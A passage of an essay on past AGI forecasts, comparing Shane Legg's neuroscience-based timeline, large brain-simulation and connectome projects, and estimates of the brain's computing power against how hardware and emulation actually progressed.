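Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel at Webmind, took a position between the two routes. By 2009 he was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. That December, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that what neuroscientists had found in the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". He thought a rough idea of which algorithms the brain uses, and how they fit together, would be enough to tell an AGI designer where to look, without a full account of the brain.

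His best example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. One common version is temporal difference learning, where the learner keeps predicting how much reward is coming and corrects itself by the error in its prediction:

error = reward just received + reward now expected later − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a sip of juice worth one unit. At first the monkey doesn't expect juice after the light, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After enough repetitions, the monkey expects one unit when it sees the light. The error is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light appears and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons and found this pattern. The neurons fired at unexpected juice, later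 fired at the light instead, and stopped firing when the juice didn't come. Peter Dayan, who later supervised Legg, helped connect these recordings to the algorithm, which computer scientists already knew.

Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He thought the discovery that the brain uses it was a good hint that they were wrong. Each hint rules out some designs, and he expected the number of remaining possibilities to shrink exponentially as hints accumulated. For example, ten independent yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 possible designs, but if neuroscientists settle six of the choices, only 16 designs remain. However, a designer could test all 16 and still fail if the difficulty lies in a component that nobody has thought of.

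Legg asked leading experts whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning within ten years, and they said they already had a pretty good idea of it. But he called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack" and doubted that neuroscientists working on it would be much use to AGI designers for at least five years. He thought *On Intelligence* was a fun introduction but contained nothing very original. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would fill the gap within ten years by developing neural networks that could do the cortex's job without necessarily working as it does.

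For about ten years Legg had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he worked out his beliefs more carefully in the 2009 post, his most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036. He had given a similar forecast at a talk in London on Halloween. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), he expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI designs by the early 2020s, and worried that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make them safe.

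Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design* quotes his argument at length and generally agrees with it. In March 2010 he presented the case to an Oxford audience. In his quite modest abstract, in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), he wrote that the brain still contained many mysteries, but that the fragments people had discovered offered useful insights for AGI.

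In the comments under Legg's post, Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of advanced AI, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year period when equally capable people disagreed. He mentioned Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates. Legg answered that few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI and computing trends all at once, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates. He admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample.

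Legg also discounted Tenenbaum's opinion because he considered cognitive science shaky and speculative, though he conceded that he hadn't had much exposure to it. This did not really answer Shulman, because although Legg may have been right about cognitive science, someone who is 90% sure should have allowed for the chance of being wrong about a field he barely knows. In Müller and Bostrom's later survey, the median respondent's 10% and 90% dates were 53 years apart.

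Another reader had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers the year before and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI, though research on the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had given him at least one new idea. He could see no timeline for when things would become clearer. Legg answered by citing reinforcement learning and repeating his argument about accumulating hints. When someone else asked for review articles or textbooks, he recommended several but warned that the useful findings were scattered, often in parts of papers or single sections of books. An outsider therefore could not easily check how many of the ten choices neuroscientists had settled.

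Legg thought the main thing missing for AGI was a learning algorithm powerful enough to stand in for the cortex, and that it would probably come from computer science. In his view, AGI no longer had to wait for a full understanding of the brain. He planned to spend most of 2010 looking into the problem. That year he also founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had studied memory and the hippocampus.

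## What the large brain projects have delivered

Legg hoped that computer scientists could find a substitute for the cortex. Other researchers were trying to simulate the cortex, and some of them received the large public budgets that Goertzel never found for AGI. Their projects are a fair test of how fast brain simulation could progress toward human-level AI.

### Blue Brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer. He planned to start with one cortical column of a young rat and work up to whole brains. A column of this kind is a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide that contains roughly 10,000 neurons. Starting with a column made particular sense to anyone who thought, as Hawkins did, that the cortex repeats one basic circuit.

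At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, Markram said his team could build a human brain in ten years. That would be 2019, a decade before Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and about two decades before Goertzel's date for the brain route.

In 2015 the team published its main result, *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry*, which describes a digital model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons. The researchers had recorded from real cells and sorted them into 55 types by shape, or 207 by shape and electrical behaviour. Nobody had traced the wiring of this tissue, so they estimated it with software that packed model neurons into the volume, found where their branches overlapped, and kept only as many contacts as biologists had counted in real cortex. This gave about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses.

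The model reproduced a range of experiments on slices of cortex and on living animals without special tuning, which is good evidence that the rules were roughly right. But it represented a typical piece of rat cortex rather than any particular rat's, so it contained nothing a rat had learned. The goal was a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, 2.8 million times as many as the model, and only four of Markram's ten years were left.

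### IBM's cat-scale simulation

A team at IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory aimed for scale instead. In *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009) described a simulator that filled almost the entire memory of a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. It ran about a billion simplified neurons with 10 trillion synapses, which the team compared to a cat's cortex. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the simulation had a little over 1% as many. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* reported a total of about 20 billion for the human brain, which is closer to the number in the cortex alone.

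Nobody had a map of a cat's cortex, so the team connected the neurons at random, though in one of its two runs the connections followed measured statistics about which kinds of cell tend to connect. A network like this can produce waves of activity that resemble a brain's, but what a cat knows depends on which neurons are connected and how strongly. The simulation therefore had none of a cat's abilities, and Markram publicly called the announcement a hoax.

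The cat-scale simulation was impressive as computing. It won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, and Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* quotes a manager of the machine who valued the runs as a test of its hardware and software. A year earlier, Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that the computer might be ready long before there was a brain model to run on it, and this had more or less happened at the scale of a cat.

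### The Human Brain Project

Markram's next project, the Human Brain Project, was much larger. The European Union launched it in 2013 and promised it €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts its final funding at €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. About 500 scientists worked on the project over ten years. Goertzel's most detailed budget, by comparison, was $25 million.

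The Human Brain Project's aim was never entirely clear. In 2012 the project described its goal as laying the technical foundation for a new kind of computer-based brain research, which would lead to new treatments and brain-like computers. Markram went much further, saying it would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won its funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he was right, the pressure that may have led AGI founders to predict earlier dates also affected academics applying for public money.

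In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the cognitive neuroscience research, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting poor management and urging the European Commission to reconsider the project's purpose. A committee of independent specialists recommended clearer goals and the return of cognitive neuroscience, and in February 2015 the board voted to disband the executive committee.

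After that, the project mainly built tools for other researchers. It produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Its members also started a trial with 356 people at French hospitals to test whether a computer model of a patient's brain can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. Much of this work is available through EBRAINS, an online platform that has continued since the project ended.

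Nobody simulated a whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and member of the project, told Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." A panel of outside experts later judged the project much more favourably and praised its atlases and simulation software, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, though EBRAINS has an obvious interest in repeating that praise. The two judgements are compatible, because the project could produce useful tools without simulating a whole brain.

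In 2009, AGI researchers predicted that a crash programme in their own field would distract scholars with administration and lead funders to back the wrong targets. The project had similar troubles. But it is a poor test of whole brain emulation, because Markram planned to fill in most of the wiring by rule, as he had for the rat. In Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the first step was to scan a real brain.

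### Maps of real brains

Tracing real brains was slow, but it produced the most solid results. In October 2024 a consortium led from Princeton University published the first complete map, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly's Brain*, a team hardened the brain in a chemical solution in 2013, and by 2018 had cut it into 7,050 layers and taken 21 million pictures. Software then traced the neurons from layer to layer, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The map has 139,255 neurons and, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*, 149 metres of wiring.

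In 2025 another consortium published a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is nearly as many neurons as in the fly's whole brain, but the piece is only 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Software detected the synapses, and people had checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest comparable piece of human brain was also about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

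Two more fly maps followed in 2026, and both include the nerve cord, which does for a fly roughly what the spinal cord does for a person. Researchers led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of a female in June. They found that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours, without a central hub in the brain (Business News This Week, *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*). This supports Sandberg and Bostrom's worry about copying a brain without its spinal cord, at least in flies. A map of a male came out in September, after ten years of work by the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and others. It is the largest complete map so far, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Researchers next want to finish maps of a young zebrafish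 and a larger part of the mouse. Januszewski and Jain, who work on the maps at Google, still consider a model of the human brain out of reach.

### What a map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of the information it lacks: the strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of each neuron. Software can often predict which chemical a neuron releases from the brain images used to build the connectome, but the images contain little else about the brain's chemistry. They also can't show how a synapse changes when the animal learns, because they record a dead brain at one moment.

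Philip Shiu and colleagues dealt with these gaps in 2024 by ignoring most of them. In their model of the fly's brain, every neuron has the same properties. It adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses them again, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When neuron A fires, it changes neuron B's total by a simple rule:

change in B = sign of A × number of synapses from A to B × w

The sign is +1 if A excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant w is the same everywhere, and the researchers set it by trial and error. If one neuron excites B through 30 synapses while another inhibits it through 10, B's total rises by 20w.

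This crude model did surprisingly well. The New York Times (2024) reported that when the researchers gave it simulated tastes, it produced the signals for sticking out the tongue. It also predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported a harder test in October 2026, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used the connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord and kept Shiu's settings. They chose 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew and wrote down in advance what would count as a success. They also ran each test on a shuffled network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

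Seven of the 15 pathways passed. Sugar made the fly's feeding neuron fire, for example, and a bitter taste stopped it, although the researchers had predicted that the bitter test would fail. Four more pathways worked only with some help or gave results that were hard to interpret, and four failed. Several of the problems had identifiable causes:

- **Electrical junctions.** A large neuron triggers the fly's escape jump partly through direct electrical links to the next cell, and the map does not include these. The signal got through only after the researchers added a substitute by hand.
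- **Synapse strength.** A smell activated 68% of the neurons in a memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To get a realistic figure, the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the synapse counts implied.
- **Chemistry.** The software had misidentified the chemical released by a pair of neurons that calm the memory centre, so in the model they excited it.

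The researchers then connected the network to a simulated body. Without any training, the virtual fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. It reached only 18% with shuffled wiring, and 2% when the researchers replayed its leg commands with its senses switched off. The result is strong evidence that a wiring map captures something important about behaviour. IBM could not have compared real and shuffled wiring, because it had no real wiring to shuffle.

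However, the researchers supplied the rule that turned nerve signals into steps. When one side of the body received a stronger signal, the virtual fly turned the opposite way from a real one. The researchers also supplied the learning rule, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses. With this rule, the virtual fly learned to avoid a smell it had approached before.

Other demonstrations deserve more caution. After the male fly's map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the ones whose code he could inspect did not really use the fly's own wiring to turn sensation into movement. One fly that played a rhythm game had been trained so heavily on a single track that it made little use of what it saw. Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu works, claimed earlier in 2026 to have put a complete fly emulation into a virtual body. The Decoder's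 *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released only the brain model from 2024, without the new part that connected it to the body.

An emulation must behave like the original brain, and for the same underlying reasons. None of these models is close to that standard. Zanichelli and colleagues rated earlier attempts to emulate several animals on ten measures and found none that scored highly on all ten. Even for the roundworm, the best model they describe, from 2024, simulates 136 of the 302 neurons and reproduces one zigzag style of crawling. It came 38 years after biologists published a wiring map of the worm's nervous system.

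### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's (86 billion divided by 140,000). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Suppose that price applied to every animal:

| Brain | Neurons | Times the fly's | Cost of a map at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1 | $14 million |
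| Mouse | 70 million | 500 | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | about 600,000 | $8.6 trillion |

Mapping a human brain for $10 billion would require a price of about 12 cents per neuron. The original worm map cost roughly $16,500 per neuron, and the price has halved about every five years since 1986. It would have to halve about every 17 months to reach 12 cents by 2040.

Mapping each neuron could also cost more in a mammal. The fly maps contain roughly 200 to 750 synapses per neuron, depending on the map, while the piece of mouse cortex contains over 4,000. Human neurons are much longer and harder to trace.

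Most of the expense of mapping brains has been human labour, which AI is starting to replace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and correcting the software's mistakes would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues think that better software has since made correction about as cheap as imaging, at least for a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to around half a billion dollars, which is less than the Human Brain Project spent.

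Even with a cheap map of the brain, researchers would need recordings of living brains to work out what the neurons do. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing each one. In mammals this may stay impossible for a long time, because light does not travel well through a large brain and electrodes reach only a few thousand cells. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to study small animals until they can infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then apply what they learn to larger brains. The plan for emulating a human brain depends on this inference, which nobody can yet make reliably.

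Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and money for scanners to be the most likely constraints. In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues instead identify experimental data as the main constraint. More money could still help to collect that data, especially since they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They think faithful emulations of animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less.

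### The date of 2040

Forecasts for larger brains vary a lot. Eon Systems said in 2026 that it would emulate a mouse within two years, which is hard to believe because nobody has mapped and checked even 1% of a mouse's brain in comparable detail. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, sets a goal of a model based on a primate's connectome in about ten years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists think emulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away".

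Goertzel's guess of about 2040 now looks too early for whole brain emulation, though it has held up far better than Markram's date of 2019. Sandberg and Bostrom's "before mid-century" is still possible, but it would require much faster progress than in the last forty years. Researchers are still struggling to explain how a fly jumps, so the ignorance of higher cognition that Goertzel blamed accounts for little of the delay.

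The timing of reverse engineering is harder to predict, because someone could find a useful principle in a fly or mouse brain long before anyone maps a human brain. The most plausible way for emulation to meet the 2040 date is for AI to take over much of the mapping and modelling, a possibility Goertzel allowed for in 2006.

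## Computing power as the constraint

Computing power was an attractive basis for a forecast because anyone could look up how fast computers were getting cheaper, while neuroscientists could not say when they would understand the brain. If hardware was the binding constraint, the date of AGI could be calculated from that trend and the amount of computing power equivalent to a human brain. But the main estimates of that amount ranged from 10^14 to 10^19 operations a second.

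### Three ways to measure a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had spent much of his career writing programs that let robots see. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he compared such programs with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which starts to process an image before the brain receives it:

1. The retina looks for edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
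2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100,000 billion, or 10^14.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 instructions a second, against Deep Blue, whose special chips did as much chess work as an ordinary computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. That is about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no measurement of the fraction. If Kasparov could apply only one part in 3,000, his close match with Deep Blue would imply that the brain's power is about 10^16 instructions a second.

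The third step is also shaky. Moravec scaled up by volume, but by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10^12. He had used neuron counts for an earlier estimate, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and got 10^13. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle allowed for 10^10 to 10^12 neurons in the brain, which by itself makes the answer uncertain by a factor of 100.

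The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the roadmap for brain emulation, counted connections instead. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied four rough figures:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He counted each bit as one operation, which gave 10^17. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain often needs many neurons to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. He used 10^17 as an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as a lower one.

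Kurzweil collected estimates from several parts of the nervous system that engineers had imitated. Besides Moravec's estimate for the retina, he used Lloyd Watts's work on hearing. Watts reckoned that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations a second, and the regions responsible hold at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. A Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum needed about 10,000 calculations a second for each neuron, which gives 10^15 for the whole brain.

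Kurzweil then raised his estimate to 10^16 calculations a second to be cautious. His August 2005 article in Forbes, excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), gives this figure as "10 quadrillion calculations a second." He thought copying a particular person's memories and personality might take 10^19, because the software would have to model the complicated way each neuron combines its signals.

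All three men assumed about 10^11 neurons, so their estimates differ only in how much computing they allowed for each one:

| Estimate | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, from the cerebellum | 10,000 | 10^15 |
| Kurzweil's working figure | 100,000 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, from synapses | 1 million | 10^17 |
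| Kurzweil, for copying a person | 100 million | 10^19 |

Moravec admitted that 1,000 instructions a second would probably not simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. Bostrom's upper bound counts the computation for every signal at every synapse. He expected researchers to find shortcuts like Moravec's eventually, but he noted that if they could find them only by studying a complete artificial brain, the first human-level AI would have to be built without them and would need more computing power.

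More than twenty years after Moravec's paper, the range of estimates was no narrower. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found figures between 10^13 and 10^17 plausible, and thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10%. He gave less weight to estimates that scale up from the retina, partly because the retina differs so much from the rest of the brain. He also warned that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists had reached no consensus.

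### From a brain estimate to a date

A forecaster with a brain estimate could get a date from a short formula:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(power needed / power available)

The logarithm is just the number of times that computing power has to double. Suppose that $1,000 bought 10^11 operations a second in 2007. That was roughly the speed of a top-end personal computer, according to J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who published a book on the future of AI that year. Kurzweil's 10^16 is 100,000 times as much, which takes 16.6 doublings. The wait is therefore 17 years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, 25 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 33 years if it doubles every two years. The other brain estimates give these dates:

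| Power needed | Doublings from 10^11 | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10.0 | 2017 | 2022 | 2027 |
| 10^16 | 16.6 | 2024 | 2032 | 2040 |
| 10^17 | 19.9 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 |
| 10^19 | 26.6 | 2034 | 2047 | 2060 |

Each tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds or removes 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years. Forecasters could therefore be badly wrong about the brain without moving the date very far. The doubling time matters more over a long wait. For a brain estimate of 10^16, lengthening the doubling time from one year to two delays the date as much as raising the estimate 100,000-fold would at the one-year rate.

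Hall made the same calculation in his book, and Foresight Institute's *HEPP* reprints it with his later comment. He multiplied neurons, connections and firing rates to get 10^17, then divided by ten because the brain does not always run at full capacity. He assumed that computers gain two and a half powers of ten each decade, doubling about every 14 months. This gave him cheap brain-scale machines in the late 2020s, and he noted that this closely matched Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI.

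The forecast date also depends on how expensive a computer the forecaster has in mind. Bostrom asked when the world's best supercomputer would match a brain. In December 1997 it ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, about six doublings short of Moravec's figure for the brain, so Bostrom expected it to reach that figure between 2004 and 2008. He expected it to reach 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, and thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He based his forecast on a $1,000 machine and, with the same figure for the brain, arrived at the 2020s, about twenty years later than Bostrom.

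### Norvig's doubt and Kurzweil's doublings

Kurzweil expected computing power to double faster over time. He thought the singularity would come only about eight years later if his estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times too low, and about 21 years later if it was a billion times too low. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so he was allowing under ten months for each doubling in the first thousandfold and about seven months for each in the last thousandfold of the billion.

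Kurzweil had some evidence that the doubling time was shrinking. By Moravec's reckoning, computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. But a shrinking doubling time is a much stronger claim than steady exponential growth, and it explains why Kurzweil worried so little about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power.

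The shrinking doubling time is also relevant to Kurzweil's exchange with Norvig at the 2007 summit about whether progress in general was accelerating. Bailey reported Kurzweil's argument that output figures miss improvements in quality. Kurzweil's example was that an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a new low-end iMac cost $1,149.

This is a good answer about output figures, and a forecast of computing power doesn't need the rest of the economy to speed up. But the example shows only that computers had become vastly better and cheaper, not that their improvement was accelerating, which Kurzweil also needed to show. Norvig's general point about acceleration applied to computers too, and only later prices could settle it.

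### The view that hardware already sufficed

Moravec argued from history that hardware was the binding constraint, and Bostrom quoted him at length. In the mid-1960s, AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers. Their budgets then fell about as fast as the price of computing, and by the late 1980s they worked on $10,000 workstations. So for more than twenty years their programs ran at about a million instructions a second, which Moravec compared to the power of an insect's brain. In the 1990s their machines became a hundred times faster, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

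If the argument is right, AI's poor record before 1990 is weak evidence about its prospects on faster machines. Bostrom drew this conclusion, which gave forecasters another way to explain the failures that Goertzel blamed on bad concepts. But the timing of the later progress doesn't prove that faster computers caused all of it. Moravec himself described how programs of the 1990s learned from examples instead of relying on hand-written rules, so better methods may have contributed. Each of these programs also did only one job, so although faster computers had improved narrow AI, nobody knew whether they would produce general AI.

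Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. According to Hall, he kept insisting that existing computers were adequate. Goertzel and Voss also thought that hardware would not delay them. This position was compatible with the estimates of the brain's computing power, because a program does not have to work as a brain does. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power, yet it multiplies faster than any person. However, calculators already existed, while nobody could point to a general learning program that ran on a cheap computer.

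Hall began between the two camps and moved towards Minsky's. In 2007 he thought a machine that could do about 3 × 10^13 operations a second would be enough, and expected one to cost $1,000 by about 2020. Two years later he found that the graphics chips in gaming computers, which do many simple calculations at once, offered about two trillion operations a second for roughly $500. In Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, he estimated that the hardware for a human-level AI would cost between $25,000 and $250,000. He assumed it would need 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. To get that range, he cut Moravec's figure by up to a factor of ten, because the retina is probably better optimised than the rest of the brain and much of the brain is wiring.

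At that price almost any university department could have afforded the hardware, so something else had to be missing. Hall thought programmers could already make a machine do most things that people do, if somebody paid for a large enough effort. The unsolved problem was building a machine that learns to do them by itself, and especially one that forms new concepts. He expected such software before 2029.

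If progress depends on hardware, machines should improve gradually as computing gets cheaper. But if somebody finds the right program after hardware has become cheap, people could run it on a great many machines at once, and the change would be sudden. Hall called the computing capacity that sits unused until then an overhang. So someone who thought hardware was plentiful could expect AGI later than Moravec did and still have more reason to worry about its arrival.

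Supercomputers soon passed the lower estimates of the brain's computing power without any visible effect on AGI. In October 2005 Bostrom added a note to his paper that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. He also saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. None of this refuted Moravec, who had never expected anyone to use such an expensive machine for AI, or Kurzweil, who expected the software about ten years after the hardware.

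### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Forecasters had a much better record with supercomputers than with cheap machines. The technology blogger Brian Wang also expected a supercomputer to reach 10 petaflops (10^16 operations a second) in 2012 and an exaflop (10^18) in 2018.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: best supercomputer at 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | By 2005 |
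| Brian Wang: supercomputer at 10^16 | 2012 | November 2011, by Japan's K computer |
| Bostrom: best supercomputer at 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 at the latest |
| Brian Wang: supercomputer at 10^18 | 2018 | 2022, by Frontier in Tennessee |
| Hall: 3 × 10^13 for $1,000 | About 2020 | Roughly on time, for the graphics card alone |
| Kurzweil: brain-scale laptop for $1,000 | 2022 | About 1,000 times too slow by his own standard |

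Frontier was the first exaflop machine in the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, but a Chinese machine may have reached an exaflop earlier. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) notes that China is known to have several exaflop-class machines but had stopped submitting them to the ranking.

The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer has taken longer and longer to double. It doubled about every 14 months between 2005 and 2011, and about every 19 months between 2011 and 2022. The next doubling took four years. LineShine in Shenzhen, the current leader, entered the list at 2.198 exaflops in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), twice Frontier's speed in 2022.

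But the ranking has become a poor guide to AI developers' computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 list, the fewest since it began in 1993, because so much hardware now goes to AI data centres. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's count of the largest known centres, which together have the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the precision AI developers commonly use, one H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, which is Carlsmith's best guess for a whole brain. These centres therefore have the raw speed of about 16 million brains on Carlsmith's guess, or about 160,000 on Bostrom's upper bound.

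Kurzweil's laptop prediction is the clearest miss. It required 10^16 operations a second, but in 2022 a $1,000 laptop with a good graphics chip could manage about 10^13. That would have matched the brain only at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The shortfall in memory was even larger. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, assuming one byte per synapse, while a typical laptop at that price had 16 gigabytes of working memory, about 6,000 times less.

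The trend in the price of computing power depends heavily on which chips one counts. Hall's figure for 2007 was 10^11 operations a second for $1,000. By 2020, when Nvidia sold a graphics card capable of 3 × 10^13 for $699, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13. That is 8.6 doublings, or one every 18 months, but more than five of them came from Hall's switch to graphics chips in 2009, and the remaining three took eleven years. These figures understate the progress that matters for AI, because chips can now do AI calculations several times faster by using less precise numbers. Even with that speedup, computing power per dollar took longer than ten months to double, on average.

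Moravec's slower schedule has proved much more accurate. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card that does about 10^14 ordinary operations a second, at a list price of $1,999. He had expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

### The cost of training

Most of these estimates were for the computing power needed to run a mind that already exists. A system that learns must first be trained, working through many examples while an algorithm adjusts it to do better. Carlsmith describes an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one image, but whose developers used about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

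Running a system requires a certain speed, measured in operations per second, whereas training requires a total number of operations. A slow computer can reach that total given enough time, and a fast one can reach it in a few months. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in thirty years, which is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds. Developers are not willing to wait thirty years for each attempt. To fit the same total into one year, they need a computer thirty times as fast as the brain, which adds five doublings to the formula. They also need to pay for failed attempts.

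Moravec saw part of this. He expected manufacturers to train robots' software on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then copy the result into every machine they sold. Spreading the cost over all the copies makes training much more affordable. But he still based his date for humanlike robots on the price of the computer inside each one. Hall also thought it was learning that needed a brain's worth of computing, but his price was for a machine that could run at a brain's speed, not for the total computing it would use while learning.

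Actual training totals are now large enough to compare with a human life. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. How these compare with a person depends on the brain estimate:

| Operations per second for the brain | Total over thirty years | GPT-4's training, in thirty-year lives | Grok 4's training, in thirty-year lives |
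|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^23 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^16 | 10^25 | 2 | 50 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |

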